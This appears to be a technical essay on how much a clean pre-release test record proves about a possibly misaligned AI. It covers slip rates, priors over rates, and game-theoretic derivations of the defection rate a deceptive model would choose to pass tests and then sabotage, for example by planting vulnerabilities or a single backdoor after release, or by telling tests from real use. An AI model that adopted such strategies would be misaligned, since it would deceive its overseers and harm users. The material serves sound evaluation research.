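# Strategically Chosen Defection Rates and the Prior over Slip Rates

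## What is a slip rate, and what does a clean test record say about it?

Before releasing an AI model, a developer usually runs it on many tasks and looks for misbehaviour. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend, but a misaligned model may not misbehave at every opportunity. A model's slip rate, written p, is the probability that it misbehaves on any one task. A clean record is a series of N tests in which the testers saw no misbehaviour. Safe models produce clean records, but so do misaligned models whose slip rates are too low for N tests to detect. The reassurance a clean record offers therefore depends on how probable different slip rates were before testing. A deceptive model might choose its slip rate with the tests in mind, but analysts often assign these probabilities as if the rate were fixed independently of the tests, like the failure rate of a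 valve.

A model's slips can be described by a rate because its output is partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one. The same prompt can therefore lead to a harmless answer on one run and a harmful answer on the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 responses for each configuration and found that every model had a non-zero failure probability even with the prompt and settings fixed. The chance of a slip also varies between tasks, and the slip rate averages over both kinds of variation. Very low rates still matter because released models do so much work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found many cases in which a "safe" model's harmful outputs were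 rare but would still occur at the scale of a real release.

### A coding assistant and a thousand tests

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A company has built an autonomous coding assistant and worries that it may plant security vulnerabilities in the code it writes. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests (N = 1,000) and will release the assistant only if none of them finds a vulnerability. After release, customers would give the assistant 10,000 tasks (M = 10,000).

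That 50% is a prior, a probability held before the evidence comes in. The probability held afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is the probability of a clean record if the assistant is misaligned, divided by the probability of one if it is aligned. The first of these is the pass probability. In the simplest version of the example, an aligned assistant never writes vulnerable code, so the second is 1 and the likelihood ratio equals the pass probability. The lower the pass probability, the stronger the evidence from a clean record that the assistant is aligned.

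### When the slip rate is known

Suppose the company knows that a misaligned assistant would slip on 1% of tasks, independently each time. Such an assistant passes one test with probability 0.99 and all 1,000 with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.000043. The odds that the assistant is misaligned start at 1 to 1 and fall to about 1 to 23,000 after a clean record, slightly below the 1 in 20,000 that Kovařík and colleagues give as a round figure. The 50% prior hardly matters, since a company that began 90% sure of misalignment would still end at about 1 in 2,600.

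A misaligned assistant that got through would plant about 100 vulnerabilities in its 10,000 tasks, so the company still has to decide whether a 1 in 23,000 chance of that is acceptable or whether to test more. Relatively few extra tests would lower the odds a lot. Each clean test multiplies them by 0.99, so every 69 clean tests halve them and every 229 or so cut them by a factor of ten. After 2,000 clean tests, the odds would be about 1 in 500 million.

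Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) write the contribution of one clean test against a rate p as −ln(1 − p), which is very nearly p when p is small. N clean tests therefore contribute about Np, and the probability of passing all of them is about e^(−Np). The evidence grows exponentially with the number of tests, but the growth can be very slow when p is small. Np is the number of slips the testers should have expected to see if the rate were p. They learn a great deal from seeing none if they expected ten, but almost nothing if they expected a tenth of a slip.

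The table works this out for 1,000 tests and a 50% prior, taking the slip rate as known in each row.

| Slip rate if misaligned | Pass probability | Chance that a model with a clean record is misaligned | Slips expected in 10,000 tasks if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 4.7% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 47.5% | 1 |

In real test suites, the chance of a clean record depends just as steeply on the slip rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this chance for AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that produces harmful output 1% of the time would have a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without producing any. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the chance rises to 59%. Keeping the chance below 5% takes 299 prompts at the higher rate and 2,995 at the lower.

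### The rule of three and the detection limit

Testers seldom know the slip rate, and how much a clean record is worth without that knowledge depends on a prior over rates. One weaker statement needs no prior at all. A tester can ask which slip rates fit badly with a clean record, in the sense that a model with such a rate would produce one less than 5% of the time. The boundary is the rate at which the pass probability is exactly 5%:

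(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. This result, called the rule of three, gives the approximate upper 95% confidence limit on the rate after N trials with no event. For the coding assistant, the limit is 0.3%.

The rule comes from medicine and statistics. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits it to papers of 1981 and 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in series of more than 30 patients. The rule is very accurate for long series. For 13,000 trials, the exact numerator is 2.9954, compared with the rule's 3 (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, *The First Positive*, 2000).

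Changing the confidence level changes only the numerator, which is ln(1/δ) for a permitted error of δ, or 4.6 at 99% confidence. Some authors, including Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a two-sided interval, which at 95% confidence gives about 3.7/N, or 0.37% for the assistant. Certifying a lower rate takes more clean runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number needed to certify a failure probability of one in a billion by sampling alone at three billion.

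It is easy to read too much into the limit, which is only an upper bound. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent (a substance given to patients before an X-ray) that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8% for the new agent, so its record is compatible with a rate more than ten times the old agent's, and equally with a rate of zero.

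The limit is also not a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the authors' own estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, implied a 5.3% chance. Because the limit was chosen to be cautious about the test, it made the diagnosis look less likely than it was.

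People have also wrongly taken 3 as a reasonable ceiling on the number of events in a second run of the same length, as Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. The rule bounds the average number, and the actual count can exceed the average by chance. For the coding assistant, a slip rate of 0.3% means an average of 30 vulnerabilities in 10,000 tasks, but an unlucky run could contain 40.

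The same equation can be used before testing. A model with a slip rate of 0.3% has a 95% chance of slipping at least once in 1,000 tests. The detection limit of a set of tests is the slip rate at which a model has a stated probability of slipping at least once, so the company's 1,000 tests have a detection limit of 0.3% at 95% probability. A model that slips more often than this will probably fail, and one that slips far less often will probably pass. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

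Developers can now reach much lower limits than 0.3% for ordinary chat. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) calculates a "detectable-incidence threshold" of about 0.003% for an audit of some 700,000 conversations. The rule of three alone would have given 0.0004%. The paper's threshold is nearly seven times higher because it assumes that the audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and because it allows for as many as ten new kinds at once. Even so, the paper warns that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

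Tests for more serious misbehaviour tend to be far fewer because each needs an elaborate scenario. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed four of Anthropic's Claude models in 297 scenarios where they could have sabotaged AI safety research. Its paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, reports no unprompted sabotage by any of them. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on each model's rate of unprompted sabotage.

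### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, the testers notice every slip, the tests resemble real use, and the slip rate is fixed. Testers can meet these assumptions only in part. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) present a basic method that assumes test inputs are drawn independently from real use and every failure is correctly labelled. They then show how to correct for tasks drawn from a different but known distribution, and how to use a cheap automatic grader for part of the labelling.

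Tests are not independent when their prompts are variations on a few templates. A model that behaves well on one variation will tend to behave well on the others, so the others add less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing N by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the company's 1,000 tests would be equivalent to about 294 independent tests, and the detection limit would rise from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation, though the direction of the error is certain because clustering of this kind always makes a clean record easier to get.

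The testers must also notice every slip. If they catch only half, a model has to slip twice as often to be caught with the same probability, so the detection limit doubles to 0.6%. Most large evaluations use another language model as the grader. In an earlier study with no confirmed sabotage, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked by hand a sample of the transcripts the grader had flagged, and all were false alarms. Checking only flagged transcripts reveals little about slips the grader missed.

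It is harder to make tests resemble real use, and running more of them does not help. Kaur shows that a clean record on one distribution of tasks puts no upper limit on misbehaviour under another unless something links the two. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version of this link the transport assumption and say that the audit does not test it. Even if the link holds, single-task rates can add up to very different risks. The same researchers consider a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten attempts at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record certifies, at 97.5% confidence, that its risk of completing the task over 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the record certifies that limit for only 10 attempts.

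A model may also be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. Williams and colleagues had a language model classify transcripts, and it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic.

The remaining assumption is that the slip rate is a constant that testing measures but does not influence. This is plainly right for a contrast agent, whose rate of side effects does not depend on the size of the trial. It is less safe for an AI system. Kovařík and colleagues recall the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode. They stress that the problem arises if a system merely behaves as if it were reasoning about the test, even without consciousness or real desires. Souly and colleagues concede that a model inclined to sabotage might do so only where it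 was highly confident of escaping detection, in which case their tests could have missed it.

A strategic model is a misaligned model that sets its slip rate to serve its own goals, given what it believes about the tests. It would choose a rate below 1%, because a model with a 1% slip rate would pass all thousand of the company's tests only about once in 23,000 tries. If the model passes, the company sees the same thousand clean results whatever the slip rate. Does the possibility that the model chose its rate change what those results prove?

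## How much is a clean record worth when the slip rate is unknown?

If a misaligned coding assistant would slip on exactly 1% of tasks, a thousand clean tests come close to proving that the assistant is aligned. The evidence is much weaker if the company expects a rate of about 1% but thinks 0.1% and 3% are both quite possible. Under one simple model of that uncertainty, a misaligned assistant has a 9% chance of passing all thousand tests, compared with 0.004% when the rate is known. A false pass is about 2,000 times as likely, even though the average slip rate is the same. The chance of misalignment after a clean record is then about 8%.

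This happens because the pass probability for an unknown rate is an average over the possible rates. Each rate p contributes (1 − p)^N, weighted by how probable the company thought it was. High rates contribute almost nothing, since an assistant with a high rate would have failed. In this example, 96% of the average comes from rates below 0.3%, the detection limit of the tests.

### From exponential to polynomial evidence

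Statisticians usually describe uncertainty about a rate with a beta distribution. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), where a controls how much weight lies near zero and b how much lies near one. The beta function B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes the second exponent, from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the average has an exact form:

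pass probability = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

For large N this is close to a constant times N^(−a). The evidence therefore grows as a power of the number of tests, far more slowly than the exponential growth at a known slip rate. The exponent is a, so how fast the evidence grows depends entirely on how much weight the prior puts near zero. The value of b affects only the constant, and works roughly like a number of clean tests already counted. The company in the opening example had a = 1 and b = 99, which gives a pass probability of 99/1,099.

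Each clean test also lowers the odds of misalignment by a smaller factor than the one before. After N clean tests, the next one multiplies those odds by (b + N)/(a + b + N). With a = b = 1, the first clean test halves the odds, but the 1,001st multiplies them by 1,001/1,002. The early tests rule out the assistants that slip often. Any misaligned assistant that remains plausible slips rarely, so one more clean result is weak evidence of alignment.

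*Another Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, a post by Wagenmakers and Bartoš on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, shows that the exponent determines which prior predicts better in the long run. Harriet bakes an unbroken run of vegan pancakes while her friends predict whether the next will contain bacon. Alex begins almost sure that bacon is rare, with a = 3 and b = 300 for the chance of bacon. Cedric has only a vague opinion, with a = 2 and b = 3. Alex predicts much better at first, but because Cedric's a is smaller, he eventually overtakes Alex, after about 2.3 million pancakes by the formula above.

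The same asymmetry appears throughout Bayesian testing. *The Whetstone and the Alum Block* (2013) describes it for a precise hypothesis, such as a rate of exactly zero. If the hypothesis is false, evidence against it accumulates exponentially, but if it is true, evidence for it accumulates only polynomially under ordinary priors. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) traces the difference to the prior density that the alternative hypothesis assigns to that exact value.

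One remedy is a "non-local" prior, whose density falls to zero as the slip rate approaches zero. A beta prior with a = b = 2, for example, would cut the assistant's chance of passing to about 6 in a million, which is lower than for a known slip rate of 1%. But this prior assumes that misaligned assistants hardly ever have very low slip rates, so a tester who uses it to get strong evidence sooner is largely ruling out, by assumption, the assistants that are hardest to catch.

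### Three ways to express ignorance

A neutral prior is a distribution over slip rates meant to express ignorance, set without considering who or what chose the rate. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½) comes from Harold Jeffreys's rule, which gives consistent answers however one expresses the rate. A log-uniform prior treats every factor of ten as equally likely, so a rate between 0.001% and 0.01% is as probable as one between 1% and 10%. It needs a lowest rate, here one in a million.

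Laplace used the uniform prior in 1774, but that prior alone can never make "this will never fail" probable. Augustus De Morgan pointed out that after 100 successes it still gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all succeeding, which he called "at variance with all our notions". In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane avoided this problem by giving "never fails" a probability of one half and spreading the other half uniformly over the remaining possibilities. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau drew attention to this neglected proposal in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023). The coding assistant example with a uniform prior has the same structure. N clean tests favour "never fails" by a factor of N + 1, so after 1,000 clean tests the probability of misalignment is 1 in 1,002.

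With the Jeffreys prior the pass probability is about 1/√(πN). The log-uniform prior is not a beta distribution, but its average is also easy to approximate. While N is well below a million, the pass probability is about

1 − (ln N + 0.577) / ln(1,000,000)

The table compares the three priors after 1,000 clean tests, starting from a 50% chance of misalignment.

| Prior over slip rates | Prior weight below 0.1% | Pass probability | Chance of misalignment after a clean record |
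|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 0.1% (1/1,001) | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys | 2% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 46% | 31% |

The second and third columns nearly match because the misaligned assistants that pass N tests are mostly those with slip rates below 1/N. The pass probability is therefore roughly the prior's weight below 1/N, and the company could have worked out most of its answer from the prior before running any tests.

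The priors differ less on expected damage than on the chance of misalignment, because those that leave a higher chance also imply that a misaligned assistant with a clean record slips less often. Allowing for the chance that the assistant is aligned, the expected number of vulnerabilities over 10,000 tasks after release is 0.01 under the uniform prior, 0.09 under Jeffreys and 0.5 under the log-uniform. This is a fiftyfold range, compared with about three hundredfold for the chance of misalignment. If a single vulnerability would be a disaster, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one, which ranges from 0.09% to 12%.

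More testing widens the gap for a long time, as the chance of misalignment after longer clean records shows.

| Clean tests | Uniform | Jeffreys | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 5.3% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.56% | 23% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.18% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.06% | 1.6% |

Under the log-uniform prior, each tenfold increase in testing lowers the pass probability by only about 17 percentage points, because it rules out just one more of the six factors of ten that the prior covers. To halve the pass probability after 1,000 clean tests, the company would need about 1,000 more tests under the uniform prior, 3,000 more under Jeffreys and 23,000 more under the log-uniform. To get the chance of misalignment down to 1%, it would need 98 tests in total under the uniform prior, about 3,100 under Jeffreys and about 1.3 million under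 the log-uniform.

The log-uniform column drops sharply once N nears a million because even an assistant with the lowest slip rate the prior allows would probably have slipped by then. From there the evidence grows exponentially again, and after ten million clean tests the chance of misalignment would be about 0.00003%, well below the Jeffreys figure. This result depends on the assumption that no misaligned assistant slips less often than once in a million tasks.

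### The dispute over zero events

Statisticians have argued about which prior to use when nothing has happened in N trials, mostly using medical examples. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, criticised priors in which a or b is less than 1, especially when either is close to zero, because such priors influence the result too much. In a 2009 paper on the rule of three, Tuyl and colleagues supported the uniform prior on the grounds that it and only one other common neutral prior reproduce the rule. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, defended the uniform prior again for data with several categories, some of them empty.

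Winkler and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from the disagreement between neutral priors. For the contrast agent given to 167 patients without a serious reaction, the upper 95% limit on the reaction rate ranged from almost zero to 1.8% as they varied a = b between 0 and 1. They concluded that an analysis so sensitive to the choice of prior cannot be called objective. They also thought it absurd that the standard neutral priors could describe anyone's beliefs, since each puts half its weight on reaction rates above 50%.

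The same complaint applies to the coding assistant. A uniform prior gives a 90% chance that a misaligned assistant sabotages more than one task in ten, and a company would need far fewer than a thousand tests to notice sabotage that frequent.

Winkler and colleagues wanted analysts to use what they know. They set the new agent's expected reaction rate at 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and supposed a 95% chance that the true rate was below 0.75%. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 fits both judgements. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected rate falls to 0.022% and the upper 95% limit to 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three.

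Browne and Eddings replied in the same journal later in 2002, in *Letters to the Editor*, both offering methods that need no prior. Browne suggested replacing 3/N with 3/(N + 1.7), which is more accurate for very small samples. Winkler answered that prior knowledge matters most when samples are small, and objected to the uncritical use of simple formulas.

Eddings proposed reporting the likelihood, which here is (1 − p)^N, and listing the rates at which it stays above a chosen fraction of its maximum. With a fraction of one eighth, the company's clean record would support any rate from zero to 0.21%. This avoids what Eddings called the "dubious representation of ignorance by probability distributions", though he agreed that decisions call for realistic priors. Winkler replied that decisions usually have to be made, so analysts should commit to a prior and show how the result changes under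 reasonable alternatives. The company also needs a prior, because it cannot work out how probable misalignment is from the likelihood alone.

Realistic priors have their own problem, which is that the conditions used to fit one may not determine a single distribution. In *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, Kerman (2011) fitted a prior for a similar medical case by the same kind of method, fixing the mean and the 95th percentile. Two quite different beta distributions satisfied both conditions, one with a = 0.042 and the other with a = 0.224.

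For the coding assistant, these two priors give pass probabilities of 86% and 64% for 1,000 tests. The first puts about two thirds of its weight on rates below one in a million, and the second about 15%. An expert who supplied only the mean and the 95th percentile would have expressed no view on how much weight belongs there. With a = 0.042, evidence also accumulates very slowly, because once N is large, halving the pass probability takes about 15 million times as many tests.

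This means that a prior can work well for estimating a rate but badly for distinguishing a tiny rate from zero. It does not discredit the contrast-agent analysis, which was meant only to estimate a reaction rate.

Kerman's own default prior sets a = b = ⅓. Kerman calls it neutral because, when at least one event has occurred, the true rate is nearly equally likely to be above or below the observed rate. This does not hold when there are no events. Kerman concedes that a clean record is not by itself evidence against a rate of zero, so any case for a higher rate must come from the prior. For the assistant, Kerman's default gives a pass probability of 5%, between the uniform and log-uniform results.

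In *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024) discuss the case for giving a rate of exactly zero its own probability when no events have occurred. The coding-assistant example already does this by giving alignment a 50% chance. We must still choose how to spread the other 50% over the possible slip rates, and the pass probability depends on that choice.

### Rates the tests cannot reach

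Much of the medical dispute concerns how high a rate might be after a clean record. A careful doctor prefers a prior that leaves room for high rates, and Kerman notes that this is why the uniform prior has a reputation for being conservative. Among symmetric Beta(a, a) priors with a ≤ 1, the uniform prior gives the largest upper limit.

For a company worried about misalignment, the same uniform prior is the least cautious of that group. It puts more weight on high slip rates and less on low ones, and a misaligned assistant can pass only if its rate is low. It therefore gives the highest limit on the slip rate but the lowest probability that a misaligned assistant has passed. Agreement with the rule of three is a good reason to use this prior to calculate the limit, but not the probability.

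The company cannot choose a prior by checking which one fits the data better. A clean record of 1,000 tests has a probability of 99.9% at a slip rate of one in a million and 99.9999% at one in a billion, so the company cannot use it to tell these rates apart. Yet lowering the floor of the log-uniform prior from one in a million to one in a billion raises the chance of misalignment after a clean record from 31% to 39%. Raising the floor to one in 10,000 lowers that chance to about 17%. If a prior put all its weight on undetectable rates, the clean record would provide no evidence against misalignment.

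Much larger test suites have the same problem at lower rates. Kaur considers how well clean results can distinguish a model with a given harm rate from one with half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean independent trials shift the odds by less than a factor of two. The uniform prior puts 0.0014% of its weight below that rate, the Jeffreys prior about 0.24% and the log-uniform prior about 19%.

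None of these priors is neutral in its effect, because each implies a particular probability that a misaligned model's slip rate is too low for testing to detect. The company needs some other reason to choose one prior over another, such as knowledge of how the slip rate arose.

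## What slip rate would a deceptive model choose?

A strategic model chooses its slip rate, so an evaluator who knows what the model wants can work out which rate would serve it best. The more often the model slips, the more it gains after release, but the less likely it is to be released. In the simplest version, the model knows how many tests it faces but cannot tell them from real use, and the company releases it only if its test record is clean.

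That last assumption matters most. A coding assistant that recognised the tests would behave well in all of them and plant vulnerabilities afterwards. If it cannot recognise them and remembers nothing of earlier tasks, every task looks the same to it, so it cannot plan to slip exactly once or wait for the 1,001st task. It can only choose one probability of slipping and apply it to every task. Game theorists call this condition imperfect recall. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) point out in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* that testers could impose it on an AI system by running many copies with identical memories, provided the tests also look like real tasks.

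### Finding the best rate

Kovařík and colleagues measure the model's payoffs on a simple scale. Not being released is worth 0, each slip after release is worth 1, and each task the model does properly after release is worth u, the compliance payoff. The model's expected payoff from M tasks is then

(1 − p)^N × [p + (1 − p)u] × M

The first factor is the pass probability, and the bracket is the average gain per task after release. M multiplies the payoff of every slip rate equally, so it doesn't affect which rate is best.

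The algebra is easier with q = 1 − p, the probability of behaving well on a task. The bracket becomes 1 − q(1 − u), and the model has to maximise

q^N − (1 − u)q^(N+1)

The derivative with respect to q is Nq^(N−1) − (N + 1)(1 − u)q^N. It is positive for small q and negative for large q, so the payoff peaks where the two terms are equal, at q = N/((N + 1)(1 − u)). The best slip rate is therefore

p* = 1 − N / ((N + 1)(1 − u))

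If u is large enough, this formula gives a negative number. The payoff is then still rising when q reaches 1, so the model does best by never slipping.

In the simplest case, u = 0, the model cares only about slips and does not mind whether it is released to do honest work or not released. Its best rate is then 1/(N + 1), or about 0.1% for 1,000 tests. The table shows why the model would not choose a much higher or lower rate.

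| Slip rate | Pass probability | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 tasks if released | Vulnerabilities expected before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.05% | 61% | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.2% | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 30 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

A deceptive model's best slip rate produces, on average, about one slip during the tests. Suppose the model raises its slip rate p by 1% of its current value. The damage it does after release rises by 1%, while its probability of passing all N tests falls by about Np%. The two effects cancel when Np is about 1. The pass probability is then 50% with one test, 39% with ten and about 37%, or 1/e, with a hundred or more. Extra tests therefore have little effect on the model's chance of passing, but they reduce the damage it can do because they make it slip less often.

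The peak is also fairly flat. At half or double the best rate, the model still gets at least 73% of the maximum, so an evaluator should read the result as "around 0.1%" even if every assumption holds.

The result can apply even if the model doesn't do this calculation. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of weeds that evolved, without any reasoning, to look like crops because farmers pull up the weeds they recognise. Selection could push an AI system's slip rate in a similar way. Selection for passing tests alone would push the rate towards zero, so it would reach 1/(N + 1) only if something also rewarded slips after release.

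### A check from an older puzzle

The same formula solves the absent-minded driver problem from game theory. A driver must pass one intersection and exit at the next to get home, but the two look identical and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Exiting at the first is worth 0, exiting at the second 4, and driving past both 1. Exiting corresponds to slipping, the first intersection to a single test, and the second to a single task after release. Dividing the payoffs by 4 makes driving past both worth u = 1/4. With N = 1, the formula gives an exit probability of 1/3.

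Most game theorists reached the same answer. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reviewed the replies to their original paper on the puzzle and found that several different approaches led to 1/3. One approach gave 5/9 instead. In that approach, the driver reconsiders at an intersection and assumes that whatever probability he picks now will also apply at any later intersection. Because he may already have passed the first one, exiting looks safer than it did when he was planning the trip, and 5/9 is the only probability he would not then want to revise.

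A model that reasoned this way would slip more often than the formula predicts. For N tests followed by one real task, with u = 0, the same reasoning gives a rate of 2/(N + 2), about double the planned rate. For 1,000 tests, this lowers the pass probability from 37% to about 14%.

Game theorists disagreed about whether this is a real problem. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), accepted that the driver weighs different considerations when planning and when acting, but found no inconsistency between the two. In their view, a driver at one intersection controls only what he does there. Piccione and Rubinstein found this assumption reasonable but saw no compelling reason to treat it as the only one. Chen and colleagues assume that a capable strategic agent would avoid such inconsistencies and keep to the rate that was best in advance. Their assumption seems the natural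 starting point, since a model that revised its rate by the reasoning that gives 5/9 would do worse by its own standards.

### How much depends on the compliance payoff

The 37% figure holds only when u is very close to zero. For small u, the best slip rate is approximately 1/N − u, and the pass probability is approximately

e^(Nu − 1)

This holds until u reaches 1/(N + 1), and the pass probability is 100% from that point on. Because N multiplies u, even a slight like or dislike of honest work has a large effect when there are many tests.

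Suppose the assistant dislikes honest work, with u = −0.1, perhaps because the customers' projects work against its goals. Each task it does properly after release then loses it a tenth of what a slip gains. With 1,000 tests, its best slip rate is 9.2%, which gives it about a 1 in 10^42 chance of passing. It doesn't choose a much lower rate because, below about 9.1%, the losses from honest work would outweigh the gains from slips, and it would rather not be released.

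The exact rate means little because the assistant's expected payoff is almost zero whether the rate is 9.2%, 20% or 50%. The prediction that it will fail is much more reliable, because any rate low enough to give it a real chance of passing would leave it worse off than failing.

Chen and colleagues study this case. In their model, a misaligned agent loses 1 if it behaves well after release and gains R if it misbehaves. They find that its best probability of behaving well is

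N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

Dividing Chen and colleagues' payoffs by R puts them on the scale used here, with u = −1/R, and the two formulas then agree exactly. They also prove that each additional test lowers the agent's chance of passing, which approaches zero as the number of tests grows. They call this the screening effect. For R = 10, the formula gives a pass probability of 45% with one test, 15% with ten and about 1 in 37,000 with a hundred.

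These preferences are meant as a worst case, because such an agent would rather not be released at all than do what its developers want. But it is also close to the easiest kind of agent to detect, because its preferences keep it from behaving well for long enough to be released.

Now suppose the assistant gains something from honest work, perhaps because it values the influence that comes with wide use or shares some of its customers' aims. If u is 0.001, meaning a properly done task is worth a thousandth of a slip, the assistant never slips. Slipping at rate p would reduce what it expects to gain from release by a fraction of about 1,000p, and even a very small p would not bring enough benefit to make up for that loss. The assistant passes every test and then keeps behaving well, because it still cannot tell that the tests are over.

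More generally, a model with a positive compliance payoff u stops slipping once the number of tests reaches 1/u − 1. Chen and colleagues reach the same threshold in an appendix and note that a single test is enough if behaving well is worth at least half as much as misbehaving. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a testing game in which the bad action has a payoff of 10 and the good action 1, so u = 0.1. With those payoffs, two tests that are certain to occur would lower the slip rate to 26%, and nine would lower it to zero.

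With 1,000 tests, the pass probability is between 5% and 95% only if u is between about −0.002 and 0.001. Below that range the model almost always fails, and above it the model passes but does no harm. The dangerous middle range is narrow, but that alone is not a reason to ignore it.

That conclusion is too hasty, because u is the value of a task done properly relative to the value of a slip, so it gets closer to zero as a slip becomes more valuable. A model may place a large positive or negative value on ordinary work and still have a u very near zero if a slip would gain it thousands of times more. If R is 10,000, for instance, honest work has negative value for the model, but the model has a 33% chance of passing 1,000 tests. The company would need about 20,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. The middle range therefore contains the models for which a single slip is most valuable, and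 these may well be the ones the company fears most.

A deceptive model can also concentrate its slips on the tasks where they are most valuable. Tewolde and colleagues extend their game to several kinds of task and note that an agent might always behave well in one kind because it hopes to misbehave in another. Suppose 1% of the coding assistant's tasks involve especially sensitive systems, both in tests and in real use. With u = 0, it would do best to slip on about 10% of those tasks and on none of the others. Its overall slip rate would still be 0.1% and its pass probability 37%, but every vulnerability would be in a sensitive system.

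Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying such results directly to real systems. In their model, a large enough set of tests can make the expected harm as small as the company likes. This does not hold if a real AI system can do harm that the testers do not recognise, or is sometimes sure that it is no longer being tested.

### A model that needs to succeed only once

The calculations so far add up the model's gains task by task, so the tenth vulnerability is worth as much as the first. For some goals, only the first would matter, because a single backdoor might give the model all the access it needs. The result for this case does not come from the papers above, but it rests on the same assumptions about testing.

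Such a model wants to maximise the probability that it passes the tests and then slips at least once. If it gains nothing else from being released, this probability is

(1 − p)^N × [1 − (1 − p)^M]

With q = 1 − p again, this is q^N − q^(N+M). Setting the derivative to zero gives Nq^(N−1) = (N + M)q^(N+M−1), which simplifies to

(1 − p)^M = N / (N + M)

The left-hand side is the probability that the model never slips after release. For the coding assistant, with 1,000 tests and 10,000 tasks after release, it equals 1/11. The assistant's best strategy leaves a 9% chance that it never plants its backdoor, because a higher slip rate would make it more likely to fail the tests and would lower its overall chance of success. Its best slip rate is about 0.024%, which gives it a 79% chance of passing the tests and a 72% overall chance of success.

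The number of tasks after release now matters a great deal. A model with many opportunities to defect needs only a small chance of defecting on each one. The table keeps the number of tests at 1,000.

| Tasks after release | Best slip rate | Pass probability | Chance of passing and slipping at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095% | 39% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | 50% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.024% | 79% | 72% |
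| 100,000 | 0.0046% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 99% | 99% |

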